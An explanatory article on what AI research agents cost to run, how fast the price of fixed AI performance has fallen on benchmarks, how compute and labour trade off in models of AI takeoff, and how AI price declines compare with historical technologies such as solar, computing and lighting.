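# The Cost of AI Research Agents and the Speed of AI Takeoff

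## What it means for AI research work to have a price

AI research agents are AI models that do part of the work of building better AI models. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can carry out a task by opening files, running commands, writing and testing code, and reading the results before going on to the next step, sometimes for hours. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues describe the change from chatbots to agents as a move from asking questions to delegating whole tasks. Agents run on computer chips, which cost money, so an hour of an agent's work has a price, much as an hour of a researcher's work has a wage. If agents can do the research that produces better agents, AI progress might speed up a great deal, and how much depends partly on what the agents cost to run.

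### What AI researchers do, and what agents do now

Two kinds of employee drive the research at most leading AI companies, and *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between them. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve more computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor runs to keep them from crashing, fix bugs and collect data. In a typical piece of work, a scientist might suspect that a change in the training method will help. An engineer then trains one small model with the change and one without it, the scientist and engineer compare the scores, and somebody decides whether to run a larger and more expensive trial.

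*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a finer breakdown, with more than sixty tasks under six headings: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. It also defines a scale of automation from 0 to 5. At level 3, the AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

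Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, rated its own research on that scale. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that over 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher. None of it had reached level 5. Claude models did the rating, which is a reason for some caution about the exact percentages.

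Agents have mostly taken over the engineering parts of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the output of the company's own agents into Epoch AI's categories. Output grew in every category between January and August, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them in choosing goals. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, a model must make a small training program run faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview averaged a speed-up of about 52 times. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes in *Automating AI Research* that AI can now automate vast parts of AI engineering,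 perhaps all of it, but leaves open how much of the research itself will follow.

Agents also fail often, and any calculation of cost should include those failures. The Rundown AI reported in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

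### Tokens, prices and chips

AI models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Inference is running a trained model to process and produce tokens, while training is the process that creates the model. The list price is what companies charge outside customers for tokens, usually quoted per million.

AI companies use list prices to value their researchers' work with agents, although the researchers do not pay those prices. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI's figure for its median researcher in October was $2,400 a day at list prices. The tokens may have cost OpenAI much less than that to produce. The production cost is the right figure if the chips would otherwise have stood idle, but if customers were waiting to buy, the list price is fairly close to what the company gave up by not serving them.

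Three research uses compete for those chips. Training compute goes into the final training of a model that the company will use or release. Experiment compute goes into trial runs and tests of ideas, most of which never end up in a product. Agent compute runs the agents that do research work. Serving customers also requires these chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes public accounts of how AI companies use their chips, therefore lists inference for customers, inference for staff, and research separately.

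Chips can move between research uses quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the chips allotted to one type of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models received about 85% of the chips this freed. An hour of chip time given to an agent could therefore have gone to an experiment instead, and the price of the agent's work includes the value of that experiment.

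### The cost of a completed task

The basic formula is short:

**cost per completed task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ probability of success**

Dividing by the success rate accounts for failed attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average per success, and one that succeeds a tenth of the time needs ten.

Take a task that occupies a researcher for three hours. At $120 an hour, the person costs $360. Suppose an agent uses 4 million tokens per attempt at an average of $10 per million, which makes $40, and succeeds half the time. Then a completed task costs $80. The cost ratio, meaning the agent's cost divided by the person's, is 80/360, or about 0.22. If the success rate drops to 10% the cost climbs to $400 and the person is cheaper, although nothing about the tokens or their price has changed. (These numbers, like those in the other worked examples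 below, are invented.)

The formula leaves out some costs, such as checking whether an attempt succeeded. If a researcher spends half an hour checking each one, that adds $60 per attempt, and at a 50% success rate the completed task costs $200 instead of $80. Experiments can make an agent more expensive than a researcher even when its tokens are very cheap. If the task includes a trial run that uses $500 worth of chips, the researcher, who gets it right the first time, costs $860 in total. The agent needs two attempts on average, and therefore two trial runs, so it costs $1,080 even if checking is free.

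Dividing by the probability of success makes sense only if a second attempt has the same chance as the first. But a 50% success rate can also mean that the agent always completes half of the tasks and never the other half, in which case retrying the failed tasks wastes tokens. Repeated runs may not add equal value either. According to *Does AI speed up research?*, agents in March 2026 seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms worth about one week of professional labor, but running an agent twice did not yield two weeks' worth. The formula works best for tasks with a clear endpoint, which much research lacks.

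### Two costs that can move in opposite directions

"Is AI getting cheaper?" can mean two things. One is whether the price of a fixed ability is falling, so that having a model complete the same task equally well costs less than it did last year. The other is whether there has been a fall in the frontier cost, which is what people pay to use the most capable model on the hardest work it can do.

The hardest work keeps getting harder. A common yardstick is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Clark gives the figures measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models: about 30 seconds for the best model of 2022 and about 12 hours for one released in early 2026. Longer tasks tend to take more tokens, and a more capable model may also cost more per token. Here is a case in which both happen:

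| | Human time for the task | Tokens per attempt | Price per million tokens | Success rate | Cost per completed task | Cost per human hour replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, best model | 2 hours | 1 million | $20 | 50% | $40 | $20 |
| Year 2, cheaper model, same task | 2 hours | 1 million | $2 | 50% | $4 | $2 |
| Year 2, best model, hardest task | 16 hours | 10 million | $30 | 50% | $600 | $37.50 |

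The price of the fixed ability fell by 90% over the year, while the frontier cost rose fifteenfold per task and nearly doubled per hour of human work replaced. Looking at only part of the table is therefore misleading: the first two rows alone suggest that agents are becoming almost free, and the first and third that they are becoming too expensive to use.

The first agent able to do everything a top researcher does will by definition be at the frontier, so the frontier cost determines whether anyone can afford many such agents at the start. How fast the fixed-ability price falls then determines how long they stay expensive.

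### Takeoff, and what might hold it back

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from matching human researchers to far exceeding them. The idea behind a fast takeoff dates to at least 1964, when, as Toner and colleagues recall, the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". A software intelligence explosion is a narrower idea, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. When agents find a more efficient way to train or run models, the same chips can support more agents or better ones, which then find the next improvement sooner. Progress stops accelerating if each improvement is so much harder to find than the last that even the larger research force takes at least as long to find it.

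A task that agents cannot do can limit even a strong loop. Suppose a project takes twenty days, with eighteen spent on coding and running experiments and two on deciding what to try. If agents finish the eighteen days' work instantly, the project still takes two days. That is ten times as fast, but better coding agents cannot speed it up further. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. OpenAI expects a similar effect in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up a growing share of researchers' effort.

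People disagree about how much this should worry anyone who expects a fast takeoff. Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if people still had to choose the directions, because each person would steer far more work than before. A tenfold limit still allows a large speedup, and the limit rises if the next generation of agents learns to do the remaining two days of work. Toner and colleagues found that experts who expect fast progress and experts who expect slow progress can both accommodate most of the evidence, since what one side sees as a barrier, the other sees as the next task to automate.

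Experiments are the most expensive candidate for a bottleneck. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running on it. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how far more of one input can make up for less of the other. If research labor becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a company that wants the same progress for the least money will use more labor per experiment, and the elasticity is the percentage by which that ratio rises. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, they must be used in a fixed ratio, such as one day of labor per experiment, so extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

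The elasticity of substitution between labor and compute matters a lot once agents are plentiful. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so the elasticity is exactly 1. In this model, multiplying labor by 100 while keeping experiment compute fixed makes progress about 12.6 times as fast. With the same starting weights, the speedup is about 35 times if the elasticity is 2, but only 2.2 times if it is one half. At one half, even multiplying labor by a million would barely increase the speedup further.

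People who study this question closely disagree by about this much. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that research labor would have to become about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. On Redwood's reading, Anthropic's own estimate implies a figure closer to forty times. Fivefold labor gives a factor of 2.4 in the model with an elasticity of 1, and fortyfold labor gives about 2.2 in the model with an elasticity of one half, so much of the disagreement may be about the elasticity, which nobody has measured well.

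### Three ways in which cost could limit takeoff

The first agents that match a top researcher could cost more than people. At a cost ratio of 5, a company would get less research for its money from agents than from hiring, and would use them only where speed or a shortage of good researchers justified the expense. Automation would then be technically possible for some time before it changed the pace of research.

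An agent can cost less than a researcher and still be a worse use of chips than the experiments it displaces. Suppose a company moves 30% of its experiment compute to agents. In Greenblatt's model, the loss of experiments slows progress by about 15%, and the agents have to add a third to the company's research labor just to make up for it. With an elasticity of one half, they have to add more than half. These amounts don't depend on wages.

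Efficiency could also improve too slowly to enlarge the supply of agents. When the stock of chips is fixed, a company can run more agents only by taking chips from other uses or by improving algorithmic efficiency, which means using less computation to reach the same performance. Say a company's agent compute supports 10,000 agents, and a year of research halves the computation that a model of any given ability needs. The company could now run 20,000 of the old agents. But if the better model it wants to run would have needed three times the old model's computation before that gain, it now needs 1.5 times as much, and the company can run only about 6,700 agents. Those agents may be good enough to make up for their smaller number. If they are not, the research force has shrunk when the loop needs it to grow.

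## Price records for a fixed level of AI performance

AI companies publish what they charge per token, and web archives preserve their old price lists. Several groups of researchers have combined these prices with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, to estimate how fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls. They treat models with the same benchmark score as equally able at that kind of task. The price of a level of performance on a given date is the price of the cheapest model that reaches the corresponding score.

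### Epoch AI's 2025 estimates

In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI tracked the price of fixed levels of performance on six benchmarks. Two test mathematics, and the others test general knowledge, PhD-level science, programming and how well users like a chatbot's answers. Epoch AI used the scores of well-known models as thresholds and recorded each time a model reached one at a new lowest price.

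One threshold is GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens. A year later, Claude 3 Haiku matched its score for $0.50, and in December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 beat it for $0.12. A trend line through the record prices falls by a factor of about 40 a year. But GPT-4 scored only 33%, and random guessing among four answers gives 25%, so this trend is for a low level of performance.

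Prices fell by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the threshold. The slowest decline was for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The fastest was for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, and it is based on four models released within seven months. Over those months the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, a factor of 63. The annual figure of roughly 900x assumes that the trend continues at the same rate for a full year. Epoch AI warned that its fastest declines came from the most recent year and might not last.

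### The cost of a whole benchmark run

Epoch AI's estimates use prices per token, which don't account for how many tokens an answer takes. That number rose in late 2024 with the release of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore measured the cost of a complete benchmark run. They multiplied the tokens that each model used by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real bugs in software. They fitted the same equation to each benchmark:

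**log(cost of run) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time**

The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)). It stretches the scale near the top, where each extra percentage point is harder to gain. *b* accounts for how much more a higher score costs at any one time, so *c* is the yearly change in the natural log of the cost at a fixed score. On GPQA Diamond, *c* is about −1.67, so the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, a year.

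The main estimates leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a customer who cared only about score and price would not buy it.

| Benchmark | Price points | Yearly fall in cost, best-value models | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall in cost, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 3.8x |
| AIME (mock) | 42 | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 7.0x |
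| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32.2x | 1.6x |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Fixing software is much closer to AI research than answering exam questions is, but there is too little data on it for a useful estimate. For the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the interval runs from a 32-fold yearly fall in price to a yearly rise of almost 50%.

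These rates are much lower than most of Epoch AI's. Gundlach and colleagues point out that they account for the number of tokens used, have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and use data that begin in 2024, which leaves out the market's earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Counting tokens probably explains only part of the gap. In a check quoted by the blog Simian Words, Epoch AI found similar declines when it used the cost of whole evaluations. The largest difference was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond, where the cost fell 200x a year and the price per token fell 400x.

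Few reasoning models existed at the time of that check. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says that the 2025 figures do not account for such models, and puts the general trend at very roughly 5x to 10x a year. In its example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score in December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold over the eight months, which is a rate of about fivefold a year.

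### New abilities get cheaper fastest

How fast the price falls also depends on how long ago AI first reached that level of performance. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) updates Epoch AI's price series with five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It finds that the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter on average since 2023, or 13x a year. But *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75x a year at first and 4.7x a year two years later.

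In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The price fell 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year, for a score that was near the frontier when the period began.

The estimates vary so much partly because prices fall fastest soon after models first reach a given score. Epoch AI's 900x estimate was for matching a score that GPT-4o had only just set. When Gundlach and colleagues split GPQA Diamond into bands of similar scores, the cost fell about 31x a year in the highest band and only 1.7x a year in the lowest, which models had reached long before.

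Costs on coding benchmarks also fell steeply early on. WeirdML consists of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code, sees the result and tries again, up to five times. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the cost of a given score halved about every two months, or fell about 64x a year. GPT-4's score cost about $0.60 per task in June 2023, and by 2025 Meta's Llama 3.3 70B could match it for $0.0014.

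The rate depends heavily on how one fits the line. For WeirdML, reasonable choices give halving times from 1.7 to 2.4 months, or yearly falls of about 30x to 150x. Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises, has only about a year of data, and the same choices give halving times from 1.0 to 2.4 months. A halving time of one month would mean a 4,000-fold fall in a year, and projecting that rate forward would be unwise. Both series track the cost of each score from the date a model first reached it, so they capture mostly the steep early decline rather than the slower one that follows.

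Even so, 64x a year is well outside the wide interval that Gundlach and colleagues found for SWE-bench Verified. WeirdML tasks are short and cost cents, while repairing a large program can take an agent many steps. The cost of longer work may fall more slowly, but 13 price points are too few to tell.

### How much of the decline is technical

Prices can fall because chips get cheaper, because companies accept smaller profits, or because models need less computation for the same result. The cause matters for takeoff because profit margins can shrink only until the price reaches the cost of running the model, while better algorithms can keep lowering that cost. Roodman and Bye suggest that the fast early decline may come partly from companies charging a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. A company running its own agents does not pay itself that premium, so its costs may fall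 more slowly than its customers' prices.

Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models to separate these causes. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it, so many providers can sell access to it, and competition should keep the price near what the model costs to run. The owner of a closed model decides who may sell it, so a price cut may reflect only a smaller profit margin.

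On GPQA Diamond the calculation goes as follows:

1. The cost of a given score falls 5.3x a year across all best-value models, and 4.6x a year for the open-weight ones alone.
2. Dividing 5.3 by 4.6 gives about 1.15x a year, which counts as the effect of competition.
3. The cost of a given amount of chip performance falls about 30% a year, which is a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43.
4. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves about 3.2x a year, which counts as algorithmic progress.

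For AIME, the same steps give about 2.5x for competition and 3.3x for algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues therefore put algorithmic progress at about 3x a year, the kind of rate that models of takeoff use as an input. Their broad definition of algorithmic progress includes better training data, distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), and designs that use only part of the network for each token. DeepSeek's best-known model of this last type uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time.

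The 3x figure is uncertain. It is what remains after removing the other causes, and its 90% interval on GPQA Diamond runs from about 1.5x to 6.8x. It also depends on counting only the best-value models. With all open-weight models included, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2x a year, which is less than the gain from chips alone. Gundlach and colleagues think that many of those models were designed for other goals, such as speed, so their prices understate what the technology can do. This is plausible, but the estimate then applies to the most economical models rather than the typical one.

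An earlier post by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, which used different benchmarks and methods, gave a range of about 3x to 12x for open-weight models. It also found that the price of tokens a model reads was falling almost twice as fast as the price of tokens it writes. Written tokens matter more for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Part of the cost of AI research may therefore be falling more slowly than the blended prices.

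### Prices across the whole market

All of these estimates follow the cheapest models, and prices in the market as a whole have fallen much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 64 benchmarks to produce a price index that adjusts for capability. Suppose a model sells for $10 all year, and a much better one goes on sale at the same price in the middle of the year. Zhu's index would show a fall because $10 now buys more capability, while an index that follows each model separately would show no change.

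Between January 2025 and July 2026, this index fell about 40% a year per token (a factor of 1.7), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%, although the average list price rose slightly. The decline came entirely from better new models that cost about as much as the old ones, since companies barely changed the prices of models already on sale.

A factor of 1.7 is far below Roodman's 13. Zhu counts expensive models as well as cheap ones, and a price per token leaves out any saving from models that need fewer tokens. Including expensive models does not explain the whole gap, because even the price of the cheapest model above a fixed capability in Zhu's data fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year. Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task and could not establish any decline. That result is weak evidence against Roodman's, because Zhu had token counts from only one date, in the summer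 of 2026, and for only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's record prices.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorted models by price instead of ability, using 62 price records from 2020 to 2026. In the economy tier, below $0.50 per million input tokens, prices halved every 1.1 years. In the middle tier they halved every 1.55 years, still faster than the two-year pace of Moore's law for computer chips. Prices of flagship models, above $5, showed no clear trend, and time explained only about 3% of their variation.

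Price trends within these tiers are a poor measure of the price of a fixed ability. When the price of GPT-4's level of performance fell from $30 to well under a dollar, that level moved from the flagship tier to the economy tier, so neither tier's trend line shows the full fall. Du's result is more useful for people who always buy at the top of the market. They have seen no dependable decline in the price per token.

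Competition seems to have a large effect on the prices of top models. Reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much as other models on average, but the factor varied widely. It was 83 in the third quarter of 2024. Then DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model at $0.55 per million tokens, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15, and for one quarter reasoning models were cheaper than other models. Du infers that the high prices came from market power, not the cost of running the models. Prices in general fell faster after May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o at a sixth of GPT-4's price and DeepSeek began selling a model at $0.14 per million tokens.

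### The bill for the newest models

People who use the best available model have been paying more for each task. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on whichever model held the record score rose between 3x and 18x a year. These rates are rough because they come from only five to seven record holders per benchmark. For models in general, the cost of running GPQA Diamond rose and the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same, though a full run now costs thousands of dollars on some models. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

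These bills rose while the price of a fixed score fell, because the record-holding models were larger and wrote longer reasoning. Across 18 models, Du found that a model that costs ten times as much to train tends to have a price per token about 2.7 times as high.

Some of the progress in benchmark scores comes from spending more. On GPQA Diamond, the best-value models improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run fixed. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, doing so slowed improvement by less than a fifth. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that scores on those two benchmarks gained more from reinforcement learning, which can make a model better without directly making it more expensive to run. If so, the cost of frontier performance in coding and mathematics need not rise as quickly as the record for science questions suggests.

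### Prices in 2026

The evidence for 2026 is mixed. Zhu's index rose by an estimated 5% or so between January and July, but the interval runs from a fall of 17% to a rise of 32%. List prices came under more pressure during the summer. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their list prices within six weeks.

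The lowest cost of matching an older score has kept falling, with GPT-5.6 Luna providing an example in the middle of the year. In August, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimated that a given capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier, and that the decline was speeding up. This estimate uses costs per task measured by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, so it includes changes in the number of tokens used. The estimated rate of decline is more than twice Roodman's average. Most likely, small, cheap models improved quickly in 2026 while the typical model on sale gave no more capability per dollar than before.

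Chips have not become cheap to rent. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers paid $2.74 an hour in mid-October for Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, and the median advertised rate was $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late-November prices for two newer Nvidia chips, $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. H100 prices rose that week.

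Prices from single weeks don't establish a trend, but they show why the hardware step in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation may not hold every year. A newer chip can do more work per dollar of purchase price while rents stay high, because rents depend on demand for chips. A B200 cost roughly 3.5 times as much per hour as an H100, so renting one saved money only if it did more than 3.5 times as much work per hour.

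### What prices cannot show

List prices are a poor guide to costs inside an AI company. Large customers get undisclosed discounts, and Zhu notes that companies may subsidize prices or set them for strategic reasons, which could leave them far above or below cost. Companies generally do not publish how efficiently they run their models. Unreleased models have no list price, which is a serious gap because the first agents to match top researchers may well do their early work inside the company that built them.

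If test questions leak into training data, a small model can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure, and the price of that ability will seem to have fallen further than it has. Zhu tested for this and found signs of leakage in six of the nine benchmarks that the test could cover. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but under one of Zhu's three statistical treatments it reduced the estimated decline in price from 59% a year to 32%. Epoch AI also cautions that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. There may also be a size below which no model can be a good general agent, however well it is trained, which would limit how far the cost can fall.

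Most importantly, exam questions are unlike research. GPQA Diamond has short questions with known answers, and a model can attempt one for a fraction of a cent. A 725-fold fall in the price of an exam answer does not make it any cheaper to run a research agent's experiments or check its results. There are very few price records for realistic work. Zhu's data contain scores for 782 models, but only eleven have a score on GDPval and twelve on the Remote Labor Index, the two benchmarks in the collection designed to measure economically valuable work.

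## How the prices of earlier technologies fell

Price records for AI models cover only a few years, which is too short to show whether a fivefold or tenfold yearly fall can last. Records for older products cover decades, and sometimes centuries. They show how long steep declines have lasted, how well people could have predicted them, and what buyers did as prices fell.

Many technologies never become much cheaper. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three sources of electricity. Over 150 years, the inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three and ended roughly where it began. The cost of nuclear power in the United States rose two- or threefold. But the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330, from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars.

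### Wright's law and Moore's law

Forecasters mostly use two rules for falling costs. Theodore Wright proposed one of them in 1936 after studying airplane production. Under Wright's law, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed share each time the total number ever made doubles:

**cost = a × x^(−w)**

Here *x* is cumulative output, and *a* and *w* are constants. Doubling *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so a *w* of 0.32 means a 20% fall per doubling. The usual explanation is learning by doing, which means that people get better at making something as they make more of it.

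Moore's law originally described the growing number of transistors on a chip. As a forecasting rule, it states that cost falls at a fixed rate over time:

**cost = b × e^(−mt)**

Here *t* is the time in years, and *m* is the rate at which the cost falls. An *m* of 0.69 halves the cost every year, however much anyone produces.

Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast when output grows exponentially. If cumulative output grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes cost = a × e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with *m* = *w* × *g*. For a product whose cumulative output doubles every year, a 20% fall in cost per doubling is also a 20% fall per year.

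Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts only when the growth rate of output changes. Suppose a company's yearly output stops growing once its cumulative output equals ten years of production at the current rate. Cumulative output then takes another ten years to double, so Wright's law gives a 20% fall in cost over the decade. Moore's law still gives a 20% fall every year, or 89% over the decade.

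### How well the rules predict

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both rules and four others on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and beer. Each technology had 10 to 39 years of data on cost and output. The paper used hindcasting, which meant fitting each rule to the data up to some past year, forecasting the years after it, and comparing the forecasts with what happened.

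Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined time and cumulative output fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. For the remaining rules, forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. Wright's law and Moore's law performed similarly because cumulative output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly better. When one of the two laws gave a large error, the other usually gave a similar error in the same direction.

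Errors grew with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues measured them on a logarithmic scale and found that the square root of the error typically rose by 2.5% a year. For example, from data ending in 2009, they projected that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, about a factor of five in either direction.

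Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They treated cost as a random walk with a trend, in which a good or bad year permanently shifts the starting point for later years. They then made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each based on only the five latest yearly changes. In the simplest version of their model, the average squared error grows in proportion to

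**h + h²/n**

where *h* is how many years ahead the forecast looks and *n* is the number of past yearly changes behind it. The *h* comes from random shocks that add up over time. The *h²/n* comes from having estimated the trend itself imperfectly, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast. For a forecast five years ahead, 30 years of data give 5 + 0.8, while three years of data give 5 + 8.3. Most records of the price of a fixed AI score are about three years long, so the estimated trend would be the larger source of error.

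The actual errors grew at about the rate this formula gives, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as it predicts because good and bad years tended to come in runs. At the longest horizons, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, but few technologies had enough data to test this. The results are also of little use for estimating how often a promising technology fails to get cheaper, because Farmer and Lafond excluded the 13 technologies without a clear decline in cost, including nuclear power.

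### Typical rates of decline

These are average rates from Farmer and Lafond's data, converted from logarithms:

| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly fall in cost | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 34 | 1.1x | 10% |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 1.4x | 30% |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | 1.6x | 36% |
| Transistors | 38 | 1.6x | 39% |
| Hard disks | 20 | 1.8x | 44% |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 2.3x | 57% |

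Most of the others were much slower. The many chemicals in the sample fell by between 1% and 11% a year.

Computing has the longest record of a steep price decline. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to modern computers, with clerks doing sums by hand. Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a given amount of computation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion according to the paper's main table, or 2 trillion according to its conclusion. Almost all of the fall came after about 1945, when electronic computers replaced mechanical calculators. The cost fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year over the next decade, 1.2 a year between 1975 and 1985, and 2.1 a year between 1985 and 1995. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that the cost has kept falling rapidly since then, though more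 slowly from the mid-2010s.

A decline can last this long because new technologies replace old ones. *The real cost of sequencing*, which compares DNA sequencing with computing, describes the long trends in computer hardware as overlapping S-curves. Each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off, and the overall decline continues only if a successor is ready. Some costs rise during the decline, such as the cost of building a chip factory, which has doubled about every four years.

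Lighting went through a similar succession of technologies. According to HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now*, a whale-wax candle gave about 0.1 lumens per watt, an early gas lamp 0.25, and an electric bulb in 1883 about 2.6. By 1990 such bulbs gave 14, and in 1992 compact fluorescent lamps gave 68. Nordhaus estimated that prehistoric people worked 58 hours for 1,000 lumen-hours of light, roughly what an old 60-watt bulb gives in 70 minutes. By 1800 the same amount of light took about five hours of work.

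Official statistics missed most of this fall. Nordhaus's earlier study, *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994), found that the statistics had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the early nineteenth century. The price of lamp fuel fell much less than the price of light, because better lamps got more light from the same fuel. The price per token can likewise understate the fall in the cost of a task if newer models need fewer tokens to do it.

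### Why AI prices look different

None of these technologies fell in price nearly as fast as a fixed level of AI performance, which becomes five to ten times cheaper each year. Even a crude comparison of AI list prices gives a faster rate than any in the table. Du notes that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $60 per million input tokens in June 2020, and that Google's much better Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 in February 2025. The price therefore fell 600-fold in under five years, or about 3.9x a year. By comparison, the price of light in Britain fell 440-fold between 1800 and 1950.

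Rapid growth in the use of AI does not explain the difference at ordinary rates of learning. Suppose the cumulative number of tokens produced grows tenfold a year, or about 3.3 doublings. If cost falls by 20% per doubling, it falls only about 2.1x in the year. For cost to fall tenfold in a year, either it would have to halve with each doubling, or cumulative output would have to grow about 1,300-fold at 20% per doubling.

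Wright's law may describe AI prices poorly. Practice at running models helps lower costs, but much of the saving comes from research into better training methods and model designs, and a company can apply a new design without first producing a certain number of tokens. Software also spreads faster than manufacturing equipment because copying it doesn't require a new factory.

Part of the difference may be the early premium on new abilities. The most powerful computers carried a similar premium. IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer had a list price of $50 million in 2002, and Nordhaus calculates that it cost about 34 times as much per unit of computing speed as a 2004 Dell personal computer. A price series that began with the first supercomputer to reach a given speed and ended with an ordinary computer of that speed would capture the loss of much of this premium as well as the general decline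 in prices.

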